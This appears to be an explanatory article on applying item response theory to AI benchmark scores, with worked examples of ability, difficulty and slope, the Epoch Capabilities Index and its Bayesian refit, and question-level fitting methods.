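# Item response theory for AI systems and benchmarks, and its use in forecasting capabilities

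## What is item response theory, and why apply it to AI benchmarks?

Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on one numerical scale. A person's position on the scale is their ability, a question's position is its difficulty, and the gap between the two determines the chance of a correct answer. Since 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, have applied the same mathematics to AI systems, replacing exam questions with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ("System" here always means the AI being tested, and "model" means the statistical model.) They want a number they can track over many years and extrapolate into the future, which no single benchmark provides.

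### Why single benchmarks run out

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics, shows the difficulty of forecasting from benchmark scores. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical ceiling is near 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting the score. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the 2020 and 2023 results would have expected 100% in 2024, but GPT-4o scored 88.7% that year. The gap isn't evidence that AI progress slowed, because scores had almost no room left to rise.

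Newer benchmarks can saturate faster. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with no stated rules, appeared in March 2026. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%, though only with a special test setup.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is. They call a benchmark saturated when the top systems score close to the highest level yet observed and so close to each other that sampling error could explain the differences. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks from the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with private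 test sets did not seem less saturated, but only four of the 60 had them. The count of 29 depends heavily on how the method adjusts for benchmark size. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, it treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, which widens the error margins and makes the top systems harder to tell apart. Using the true question counts changed the ranking of benchmarks little, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category.

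Benchmarks are just as uninformative at the bottom of their range as at the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. On WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score near the top. The post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a single benchmark wide enough for all of these systems would give noisy results. A benchmark with 1,000 questions of similar difficulty separates systems finely, but only within a narrow range of ability. If the 1,000 questions range from very easy to very hard, only a few are near any given system's level.

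So a long trend has to span several benchmarks, and their percentages are not on a common scale. A score of 45% on a hard test indicates more ability than 45% on an easy one, and item response theory estimates how much more.

### Ability, difficulty and slope

Item response theory starts from a table of scores, with one row for each system and one column for each item. An item can be a single question, as in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, by Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues. Their table covered 161 systems and the 11,873 questions of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, with a right-or-wrong result in every one of its 1.9 million cells. An item can also be a whole benchmark, with a percentage in each filled cell. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of their table.

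The simplest formula for a cell is the Rasch model:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here p is the probability of a right answer or, if the item is a whole benchmark, the expected score. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and p is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a system is expected to score 50%. If ability is one unit above difficulty, exp(−1) is 0.37 and p is 1/1.37, or 73%. Two units give 88%, three give 95% and four give 98%.

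Rearranging the formula gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty. The left-hand side is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success. It converts a score between 0 and 1 into a number with no upper or lower limit, which removes the ceiling at 100%. In logits, the step from 95% to 98% is about as large as the step from 50% to 73%, though it looks trivial on a chart of percentages.

Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. The two-parameter model gives each item its own slope, which psychometricians call discrimination:

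p = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A worked example comes from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public ability scale. On that scale, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A system with ability 150 is 4.6 points above both. For WeirdML, the exponent is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37, and the expected score is 1/(1 + exp(−0.37)), or 59%. For ARC-AGI, the exponent is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, which gives 72%. Below the shared difficulty, the order reverses, and a system at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML but only about a quarter on ARC-AGI.

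The slope also affects how long a benchmark stays useful. Raising the expected score from 20% (a logit of −1.39) to 80% (+1.39) takes an ability gain of 2.77 divided by the slope, which is about 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. Epoch AI anchors its ability scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two systems came out roughly a year apart, and the 20-point gap between them is larger than the whole useful range of ARC-AGI. The formula therefore predicts that a benchmark with a steep slope will saturate quickly when systems are improving fast.

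Calibration estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes, which cannot be observed directly. Software searches for the values that bring the formula's predictions closest to the scores in the table. Ability and difficulty enter the formula only as a difference, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore a convention, as is the size of the unit, and an ability of 150 can be interpreted only by comparison with other systems and items.

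Both formulas run from 0% to 100%, and real tests often do not. On a question with four options, guessing alone gives 25%. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, allowed for this with a third parameter, a floor c:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

With c at 0.25, a system whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, halfway between the 25% floor and 100%. Rodriguez and colleagues added a cap on this probability to account for questions that have a wrong answer key or no correct answer. For MMLU, this cap would be about 93%.

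### What average accuracy leaves out

The usual summary of a score table is average accuracy, the share of items a system gets right. It gives hard and easy items equal weight. It also gives full weight to items that every system solves or that none does, although Lalor and colleagues note that these items provide no useful information about how systems differ.

Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two imaginary trivia players, Ken, with ability 4, and Burt, with ability 2. A third of the questions have difficulties between 0 and 1, a third between 2 and 3, and a third between 6 and 7. Using the middle of each band, the Rasch formula gives Burt an expected accuracy of 40% and Ken 62%. If each improves by one unit, Burt rises to 53% and Ken to 70%. Their gains in ability are equal, but Ken's accuracy rises less because few questions are just above his level. A chart of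 accuracy over time would flatten at that point solely because of how the test's questions are distributed.

Empty cells are a bigger problem. Suppose one system has taken only a benchmark of difficulty 0 and scored 73%, while another has taken only a benchmark of difficulty 3 and scored 50%. Average accuracy ranks the first system higher, but the Rasch formula gives the first an ability of 1 and the second an ability of 3. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) argues that simple averages fail when the table is sparse and the items differ widely in difficulty.

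When every system takes the same right-or-wrong items, the Rasch model ranks systems exactly as accuracy does, because its ability estimate depends only on the number of right answers. The two-parameter model weights each item by its slope, not its difficulty. So neither model gives extra credit for hard items, although people sometimes describe item response theory that way. Difficulty does matter for the distances between systems and, above all, for comparing systems that took different items.

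Item response theory should improve rankings only modestly when the table of results is full, and Rodriguez and colleagues found a modest improvement. They drew separate samples of SQuAD questions, ranked the systems on each, and checked how well the rankings agreed. Rankings by ability agreed better across samples than rankings by accuracy, most clearly when the samples were small. They also hid 10% of the results and predicted them from the rest. All their item response models beat an ordinary logistic regression on the main measure of predictive accuracy, which suggests that the S-shaped curve is at least a fair description of how those systems behaved.

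### Two assumptions

Unidimensionality is the assumption that one ability accounts for performance on all items. A system that is strong at code and weak at reading images still gets a single position on the scale, and the model treats the unevenness as noise.

Local independence is the assumption that, once we know a system's ability, its result on one item tells us nothing more about its result on another. This lets the software calculate the probability of the whole table of results by multiplying the probabilities of the individual results. That calculation would be wrong for two questions about the same passage, for example, if a system that misreads the passage gets both wrong.

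### From school exams to capability indices

Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, set out much of the theory in the early 1950s, including the curve that links ability to the probability of a right answer. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the model named after him in 1960. Allan Birnbaum worked out the logistic form with a separate slope for each item, and his chapters in a 1968 textbook by Lord and Melvin Novick made it widely known. For years, the computing required to estimate a curve for every question at once limited the method's use. Large testing programmes began adopting it in the 1980s, and it now underlies exams such as the GRE, the SAT and the TOEFL.

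*Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) lists a 2013 study in which Hopkins and May used item response theory to estimate the ability of machine translation systems from human judges' verdicts. Lalor and colleagues, who believed in 2016 that they were the first to apply the theory to language technology, had people take the test instead. They chose 180 pairs of sentences from SNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. About 1,000 online workers answered each half of the set. The researchers then removed, round by round, the items that fitted the curve badly or barely distinguished stronger respondents from weaker ones. They had calibrated the scale on the workers' answers, so an ability score of 1.2 placed a system 1.2 standard deviations above the average worker.

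In 2019 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues were the first in machine learning to study calibration on the systems' own answers, which removes the need for the thousand workers. In 2021 Rodriguez and colleagues proposed leaderboards that estimate ability and difficulty together, and *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* examined 29 datasets using the answers of 18 systems. By then SNLI, the source of the 2016 scale, was among the datasets that no longer separated strong systems. By 2024 researchers were using the method to save money, with subsets of as few as 100 questions that reproduce the ranking from a full benchmark. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied adaptive testing, a method from education that picks each question to suit the system's estimated ability. On MMLU, it gave more valid and steadier results than random sampling while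 using a fiftieth as many questions.

Most of this work sought better or cheaper ways to compare the AI systems available at the time. In 2025, Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used the method to study long-run trends by treating whole benchmarks as items. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies their approach to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. It now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and has no maximum score. Anthropic has adapted the code for its own index, which uses mostly internal benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, few results link the internal data to the public data, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

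## How does a table of benchmark scores become one scale?

Software puts benchmark scores on one scale with a joint fit, which estimates every system's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at the same time. It can't estimate them one by one because each depends on the others. The ability a score indicates depends on how hard the benchmark is, and the only evidence of how hard it is comes from the scores of the systems that took it.

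### A fit by hand

Suppose that three systems, A, B and C, have taken two benchmarks, X and Y.

| System | Score on X | Logit on X | Score on Y | Logit on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 5% | −3 |
| B | 73% | 1 | 27% | −1 |
| C | 88% | 2 | 73% | 1 |

In logits, the two-parameter formula is a straight line:

logit = slope × (ability − difficulty)

We start by setting X's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The formula for X then reduces to logit = ability, and the abilities of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2.

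We can now use the abilities to work out Y's slope and difficulty. Ability rises by 1 from A to B and again from B to C, and each time the logit on Y rises by 2, so Y has slope 2. Its difficulty is the ability at which the logit is zero. The logit is −1 for B, at ability 1, and 1 for C, at ability 2, so it is zero halfway between them, at 1.5. For A, at ability 0, these values give a logit of 2 × (0 − 1.5) = −3, which matches the table.

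The table has six scores, and the formula has seven parameters: three abilities, two difficulties and two slopes. We set two of these ourselves, which leaves five to estimate. Because there is one more score than there are values to estimate, we can also test the formula. If B's logit on Y had been anything other than −1, no set of values would have reproduced the whole table.

Real tables never fit exactly, so the software looks for the best fit, usually by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Suppose B had scored 38% on Y, a logit of −0.5. With the gaps measured in logits, the best fit gives Y a difficulty of 1.41 and a slope of 2.03, and raises B's ability from 1 to 1.13. It also moves A from 0 to −0.05 and C from 2 to 1.92, although their own scores haven't changed, because B's score changes the estimates for Y, which is part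 of the evidence about A and C.

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can also shift slightly when new systems or results are added, even for systems whose own data are unchanged, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. An ECI value therefore depends on the version of the table, and anyone who quotes one should give its date.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

We chose X's difficulty of 0 and slope of 1 arbitrarily. We could multiply every ability and difficulty by 10, divide every slope by 10, and then add 100 to every ability and difficulty. A, B and C would have abilities of 100, 110 and 120. X would have difficulty 100 and slope 0.1, and Y would have difficulty 115 and slope 0.2. C's logit on Y would still be 0.2 × (120 − 115) = 1, and every other prediction would also stay the same.

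Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability, because no amount of data could determine which version is right. The zero and unit of a temperature scale are arbitrary in the same way, and Celsius fixes them by setting the freezing point of water at 0 and the boiling point at 100. An ability scale also needs two fixed numbers, which can be the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, as in the example, or the abilities of two systems.

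Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of zero and unit. B is halfway between A and C in both versions above, but C is "twice as able" as B only in the first, where their abilities are 2 and 1. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest expressing differences on their scale in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". OpenAI's o1-mini is about half such a jump above GPT-4.

### The 2025 fit

Ho and colleagues estimated an ability for each of 179 systems, and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks. That makes 255 unknowns, or 253 once the zero and unit of the scale are fixed. They had 1,324 scores, about five per unknown, compared with 1.2 in the hand-worked example. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any rise in estimated ability over time comes from the scores rather than from an assumption.

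The software starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, so it predicts 50% in every cell. It then adjusts all the values together, step by step, to reduce the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, measured in the scores themselves, not in logits. This takes a few seconds at most.

The total that the software minimises also includes a penalty on large values, with a strength of 0.1. Otherwise, some estimates could grow indefinitely. If every system scored 0% on a benchmark, for example, a difficulty of 10 would fit well, 20 slightly better and 1,000 better still. The penalty prevents this but introduces a small bias towards moderate values.

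Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. A system's ability is then the logit of its expected score on WinoGrande. GPT-5's ability of 2.65 corresponds to an expected score of 93%, and GPT-4's 1.60 to 83%. Using other benchmarks as the anchor changed the estimates little.

They also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. In cross-validation, which hides part of the data and predicts it from the rest, the mean squared error was 0.0098 for the S-shaped curve and 0.0095 for the straight line, a typical miss of about 10 percentage points for both.

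The S-shaped curve and the straight line fit the scores almost equally well, so claims about the relative size of two gaps are less secure than claims about which system is ahead. Epoch AI's FAQ describes the ECI as linear, so that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Under the S-shaped curve, this means that both gains multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. For WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, ten points multiply the odds by 2.2. Under the straight line, equal gains would add equal numbers of percentage points.

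In a version of the fit that included older data, GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) had an ability of 1.01, GPT-4 had 1.62 and GPT-5 had 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was thus about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This has surprised people, because many users found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual. They also warn that the estimates for early systems rest on sparse data.

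Ho and colleagues calculated error bars by measuring how far an estimate could move before the fit became 5% worse. The bars are wide for the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which few systems have scored well. Almost all scores on these benchmarks lie on the flat, lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates how hard the benchmarks are. The bars help identify weak estimates, but the 5% threshold is arbitrary, so they don't show how likely the true value is to lie inside them.

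### From WinoGrande units to ECI points

The first version of the ECI used the same approach, but its anchors were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, and GPT-5, at 150. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so a gap of 0.84 becomes 20 points and one unit becomes 23.8 points:

ECI = 130 + 23.8 × (ability − 1.81)

The table below shows the results of this conversion for five other systems and compares them with an early release of the index. Epoch AI based that release on 1,123 scores for 147 systems on 39 benchmarks.

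| System | Ability (Ho and colleagues) | Converted to ECI points | Early ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.94 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 125.69 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 136.49 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 145.90 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 146.7 | 144.25 |

Four of the five agree to within a point, even though the two fits used somewhat different data. OpenAI's o3 is 2.4 points lower in the early ECI, but Epoch AI's score for it had risen to 147.06 by 1 September 2026. The 90% interval for that later score, 145.34 to 148.51, is entirely above the early figure.

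Part of the rise may come from a change in how systems are listed. The early release listed each reasoning setting of a system separately, such as "medium" and "high", which lets the system reason for longer. The September list has a single entry for o3 and doesn't specify a reasoning setting.

The early release also shows why small gaps between scores need error bars. GPT-5 scored 150.00 on the medium setting, which served as the anchor, and 149.63 on the high setting. But the high setting did better on both of the mathematics benchmarks that Epoch AI listed alongside these scores, with 91% against 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% against 25% on FrontierMath. Results on other benchmarks must have lowered its overall score, and a difference of 0.37 points is too small to support a ranking.

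### The Bayesian index of 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it fits the index. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, say it did so because the new method has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between systems.

A Bayesian fit produces a probability distribution for each unknown, while least squares produces a single best value and the statistician has to add the error bars afterwards. The Bayesian fit starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value is before anyone looks at the scores, and then gives more weight to values that make the observed scores more probable. Epoch AI kept the formula for the expected score but changed the assumptions about how actual scores scatter around it.

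**Noise.** The scatter now follows a beta distribution, a family of curves that lie entirely between 0 and 1, as benchmark scores do. Epoch AI sets its width as follows:

standard deviation = 2 × noise × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

Each benchmark has its own noise value, which is the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. If the noise is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2.8 points at 98%. A score five points below the expected one is therefore half a standard deviation low at 50%, but 1.8 standard deviations low at 98%. Least squares would penalize both misses equally.

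Scores near the ends of the range thus gain influence. The beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first clips scores to between 0.001 and 0.999. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects to how clipping affects perfect scores.

A noise value of 0.1 is also the centre of Epoch AI's prior for a typical benchmark. Luck alone would produce that much scatter on a test of only 25 questions, but many benchmarks have hundreds or thousands, and luck produces less scatter on longer tests. The noise therefore also has to include differences in how people ran the tests, as well as strengths and weaknesses that a single ability can't express.

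Since the fit estimates noise separately for each benchmark, erratic benchmarks get less weight. At an expected score near 50%, a benchmark with a noise of 0.05 has roughly 16 times the weight of one with the same slope and a noise of 0.2. A benchmark that tests an unusual skill can also look noisy and lose weight, even if all its scores are accurate.

The priors for ability and difficulty are flat, so every value between −50 and 50 on a raw scale is equally plausible at the start. For slopes and noise, Epoch AI uses hierarchical priors, with which the fit estimates how much benchmarks differ from one another and uses this to moderate the estimate for each one. A benchmark with few scores gets a slope close to the typical value, while one with many gets a slope that mostly reflects its own data. The penalty in the 2025 fit also discouraged extreme values, but Ho and colleagues set its strength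 by hand, while the Bayesian fit estimates it from the scores.

The raw scale needs a zero and a unit too. Epoch AI requires the difficulties to add up to 0 and the slopes to multiply to 1, so no single benchmark sets the zero and unit as WinoGrande did. Under these rules, benchmarks X and Y from the first example would have slopes of 0.71 and 1.41 and difficulties of −1.06 and 1.06. The abilities of A, B and C would be −1.06, 0.35 and 1.77 instead of 0, 1 and 2. But if we then set A at 130 and C at 150, B is 140 whichever set of abilities we start from.

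**Sampling.** The current fit is much larger than the one from 2025. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which is taken directly from the fit's settings, lists 59 benchmarks and 264 systems, more than the 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's overview. The fit has over 400 unknowns, because each system has an ability and each benchmark has a difficulty, slope and noise value, and no formula gives their joint distribution directly.

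The software approximates the posterior distribution by drawing samples. Each draw is a complete set of values for all the unknowns, and sets that agree better with the scores and the priors are drawn more often. Epoch AI runs four separate sequences of draws, called chains, and takes 1,000 draws from each after a warm-up.

Ability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated, which makes sampling slow. If a group of systems were all somewhat more able, and the benchmarks they took somewhat harder, the predicted scores would hardly change, so the software has to explore many combinations that fit about equally well. A short pilot run measures these correlations, and the main run uses them to sample more efficiently. Without the pilot, the fit would need about 12,000 draws per chain. Epoch AI accepts a fit only if the chains agree closely and the draws contain as much information about each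 unknown as 400 independent draws would. Otherwise it runs the fit again with more draws.

A system's published ECI is the average of its values across the draws. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values, so with 4,000 draws it leaves out the lowest 200 and the highest 200.

These intervals depend on the assumptions of the fit, including that each system has a single ability and that errors are independent across benchmarks. If two benchmarks test nearly the same thing, the fit counts them as separate evidence, and the interval is too narrow.

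### Why the anchors have no error bars

Epoch AI converts each draw to ECI points separately, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to exactly 130 and GPT-5 to exactly 150 each time. The two anchors therefore have no uncertainty on this scale, and any other system's interval describes its position relative to them. Uncertainty about the anchors' raw abilities appears in the other systems' intervals instead, so the fixed scores don't mean that we know more about the anchors than about other systems.

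Suppose that in one draw the raw abilities are 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3 for GPT-5 and 4 for a newer system. Two raw units equal 20 points, and the newer system gets an ECI of 160. In another draw, only GPT-5's raw ability is different, at 3.2. Now 2.2 raw units equal 20 points, so the newer system's ECI falls to 157.

This effect grows with distance from the anchors, and frontier models now score far above them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the one between the two anchors. Epoch AI says in its FAQ that it may revisit its choice of anchors as new systems and benchmarks arrive.

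### Comparing two systems

We can also use the draws to compare two systems directly. If one has the higher ability in 95% of the draws, then under the fitted model the probability that it is the more able system is 95%.

Checking whether two systems' published intervals overlap is a poorer test of which system is ahead than comparing their abilities within each draw. Systems that took the same benchmarks share some of their uncertainty, because draws in which those benchmarks are harder also give both systems higher abilities. One system can therefore lead in nearly every draw even though the two intervals overlap.

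Epoch AI now uses the older method, which it calls frequentist, only for its separate Cyber ECI. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI adds 34 of them and refits the whole table, as its *Domain-specific ECI* explains. Its other domain indexes build on the Bayesian fit. For these, Epoch AI takes the benchmark difficulties and slopes from each draw and re-estimates only the systems' abilities. The intervals come from about 10,000 such re-estimates, using bootstrap samples, which are random resamplings of the data.

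### What moved in the results

The change in method could shift the scores of every system except the anchors, whose scores were fixed. On 16 September 2026, seven weeks before the change, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to *Alexander Barry*, Epoch AI's page listing Barry's work. GPT-6 Astra's score was 169, the previous high, when Claude Fable 5.2 set its record a week after the change.

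GPT-6 Astra's score had risen three points in eight weeks, from 166 in September to 169 in November. The new method and new benchmark results may both have contributed, but the two published scores aren't enough to tell how much each did. Comparing scores published at different times can therefore be misleading. Subtracting GPT-6 Astra's September score from Claude Fable 5.2's November score of 174 gives a lead of eight points, but on the November scale the lead was five.

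## Should an item be one question or a whole benchmark?

Psychometricians developed item response theory for right-or-wrong answers to single questions, but the ECI treats each benchmark's average score as one item. Ho and colleagues did this because many benchmarks have only a published average, and because they wanted to cover as many kinds of task and levels of difficulty as possible. Earlier question-level studies of AI systems covered far fewer benchmarks, and so a shorter period of AI history.

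### What an average hides

A benchmark's average score can't show which questions a system solved, so two systems that both score 50% may have solved the same questions or opposite halves of the test. It also can't show that a question has a wrong answer key.

Averaging also changes the shape of the curve. Suppose every question in a benchmark has a slope of 1, but half have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2. A system with ability 0 has an 88% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 12% chance on a hard one, so it should average 50%. At ability 1 the chances are 95% and 27%, and the average is 61%. On a single question with slope 1 and difficulty 0, the same gain in ability would raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 73%. Between abilities 0 and 1, the benchmark therefore behaves like an item with a slope of about 0.45. Between abilities 0 and 4 the implied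 slope is about 0.68, so no single slope fits the whole range.

So a shallow slope for a whole benchmark can mean that its questions differ widely in difficulty, or that each question separates systems poorly. Only question-level data can distinguish the two.

Question-level results are becoming easier to find. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation requires them. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository that includes them, and demonstrates its use by applying item response theory to three datasets. The puzzles in one of these, Wordle Arena, were generally harder than the science questions in GPQA Diamond and varied more in difficulty. This suggests that GPQA Diamond could go from hard to saturated quickly, while Wordle Arena will probably keep some difficult puzzles.

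For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a question is a task with many steps. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the result depends as much on the scaffold (the software through which a system acts) as on the system itself. Agent benchmarks also have few tasks. Terminal-Bench has 89 and CyBench has 40.

### Choosing questions to suit the system

For their adaptive tests, Hofmann and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model separately to each of six benchmarks, using the answers of 102 systems. At each step, their method, Fluid Benchmarking, picks the unused question with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer would sharpen the estimate of the system's ability:

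information = slope² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the system's estimated chance of a right answer. For a question with slope 1, the information is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.05 when p is 95%. The method therefore gives stronger systems harder questions.

They tested this on six language models, each at 61 to 94 stages of its training, and checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same skill. With ten random questions and ordinary accuracy, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Replacing accuracy with estimated ability cut the error to 14.1 places, and choosing the questions adaptively as well cut it to 10.1. With 500 questions, the two changes together cut the error only from 9.1 to 8.3, so the method matters most for short tests.

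Adaptive selection also avoids faulty questions. A random sample of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while an adaptive selection of the same size contained 0.01. Mislabelled questions tend to have low slopes, and the formula squares the slope, so they are rarely selected. A benchmark average gives them the same weight as every other question.

### Using probabilities as well as right and wrong answers

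AI systems can supply the probability they assign to each answer, which human test-takers rarely do. If two systems both choose the right option, but one assigns it a probability of 95% and the other 40%, they get the same right-or-wrong score.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combine both kinds of data in a "fractional-response" version of the two-parameter model. For each result, the fit adds the following penalty to a total that it minimises:

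penalty = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

The value p comes from the usual S-shaped curve. If a system reports probabilities, q is the probability it gave to the correct option. Otherwise, q is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Systems that report only final answers can therefore share a scale with systems that report probabilities.

Takayama and Shimizu simulated 100 systems answering 100 questions, with each answer recorded only as right or wrong. Adding 50 systems that reported probabilities reduced the uncertainty in the questions' difficulties and slopes slightly more than adding another 100 systems with right-or-wrong results. When they instead started with 100 systems that reported probabilities and added some with only right-or-wrong results, the estimates at first became worse, because the fit gave the noisier results equal weight. The size of these effects depends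 on how much the probabilities scatter, which the simulation assumed.

The method also assumes that both kinds of data have the same expected value, which was not fully true of real data. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results for 6,544 entries. Of these, 6,465 came only from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that records probabilities, and 57 came only from HELM, a Stanford project that records right and wrong answers. For the 22 systems in both, the HELM data tended to give higher ability estimates.

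Much of the gap seems to come from different definitions of a score. A system that gives the correct option a probability of 60% on every question scores 60% by average probability, but 100% if it always chooses the option with the highest probability. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the leaderboard's probabilities into choices this way, the accuracies came much closer to HELM's.

The approach is of limited use for frontier systems. Some companies do not reveal probabilities, and a system that reasons before it answers has no simple probability for each option. According to Ho and colleagues, every system that advanced the frontier in their data after October 2024 was a reasoning system.

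### Thousands of questions, few systems

A question-level fit must estimate a difficulty and a slope for every question from the answers of the tested systems. If we already knew the systems' abilities and used the Rasch model, the standard error of a question's difficulty would be roughly:

standard error = 1 / √(number of systems × p × (1 − p))

If 100 systems each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is 0.2 logits. If each has a 5% chance, it is 0.46. The error is larger in real fits, which must also estimate the abilities and slopes. Halving the error takes four times as many systems. Adding questions improves the estimates of ability but does little for the estimates of each question's difficulty and slope. Takayama and Shimizu note that asking one system the same question repeatedly does not create new test-takers.

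AI datasets often have many more questions than systems. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a model fitted to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, using data from 192 systems. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) analysed 140 systems on 500 mathematics questions, and 2,211 systems on six larger sets with up to 12,032 questions. The standard program mirt failed to converge on four of those six sets, while their algorithm worked on all six and ran at least 41 times as fast as the quickest alternative.

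Faster software doesn't make up for having too few AI systems to test. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated tests under 18,000 conditions, with questions and abilities modelled on six real benchmarks. Conventional estimation methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that did scale could give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few systems or when the systems' abilities were not normally distributed.

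The shortage is worst for hard questions, which only a few recent systems can solve. If a whole benchmark is treated as one item, only its difficulty, slope and perhaps a noise value need to be estimated, and luck on individual questions largely averages out. With the data that exist, benchmark averages are therefore better for estimating a trend across many years and benchmarks. Question-level fits are better for short tests and for finding bad questions, if enough systems have answered the questions.

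### When results on two items move together

Both kinds of fit assume local independence, meaning that ability alone should account for any link between a system's results. Questions about a shared passage, puzzles built from one template, and coding tasks from one repository can all break this assumption. In the coding case, familiarity with the repository helps on every task. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) notes that even content irrelevant to the tested skill can link items.

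Whole benchmarks can overlap as well. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 of the hardest tasks from an older benchmark, BIG-bench, so a table with both would count those tasks twice. Results also move together when benchmarks depend on the same second ability that the scale leaves out.

The usual check is Q3, a statistic that the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. We subtract each system's expected result on an item from its actual result to get a residual. Q3 is the correlation, across systems, between the residuals on two items, and it is near zero when the results are independent. Suppose ten systems each have a 50% chance of answering each of two questions correctly. Four get both right, four get both wrong, one gets only the first right, and one gets only the second right. The residuals are all +0.5 or −0.5, and they match for eight systems and differ for two, so Q3 is (8 − 2)/10,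 or 0.6.

Researchers often examine pairs of questions with values above 0.2. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), a study of a university physics test, found one pair at 0.24 and another at −0.23. The negative value caused little concern, since shared content should make students do well on both questions or badly on both.

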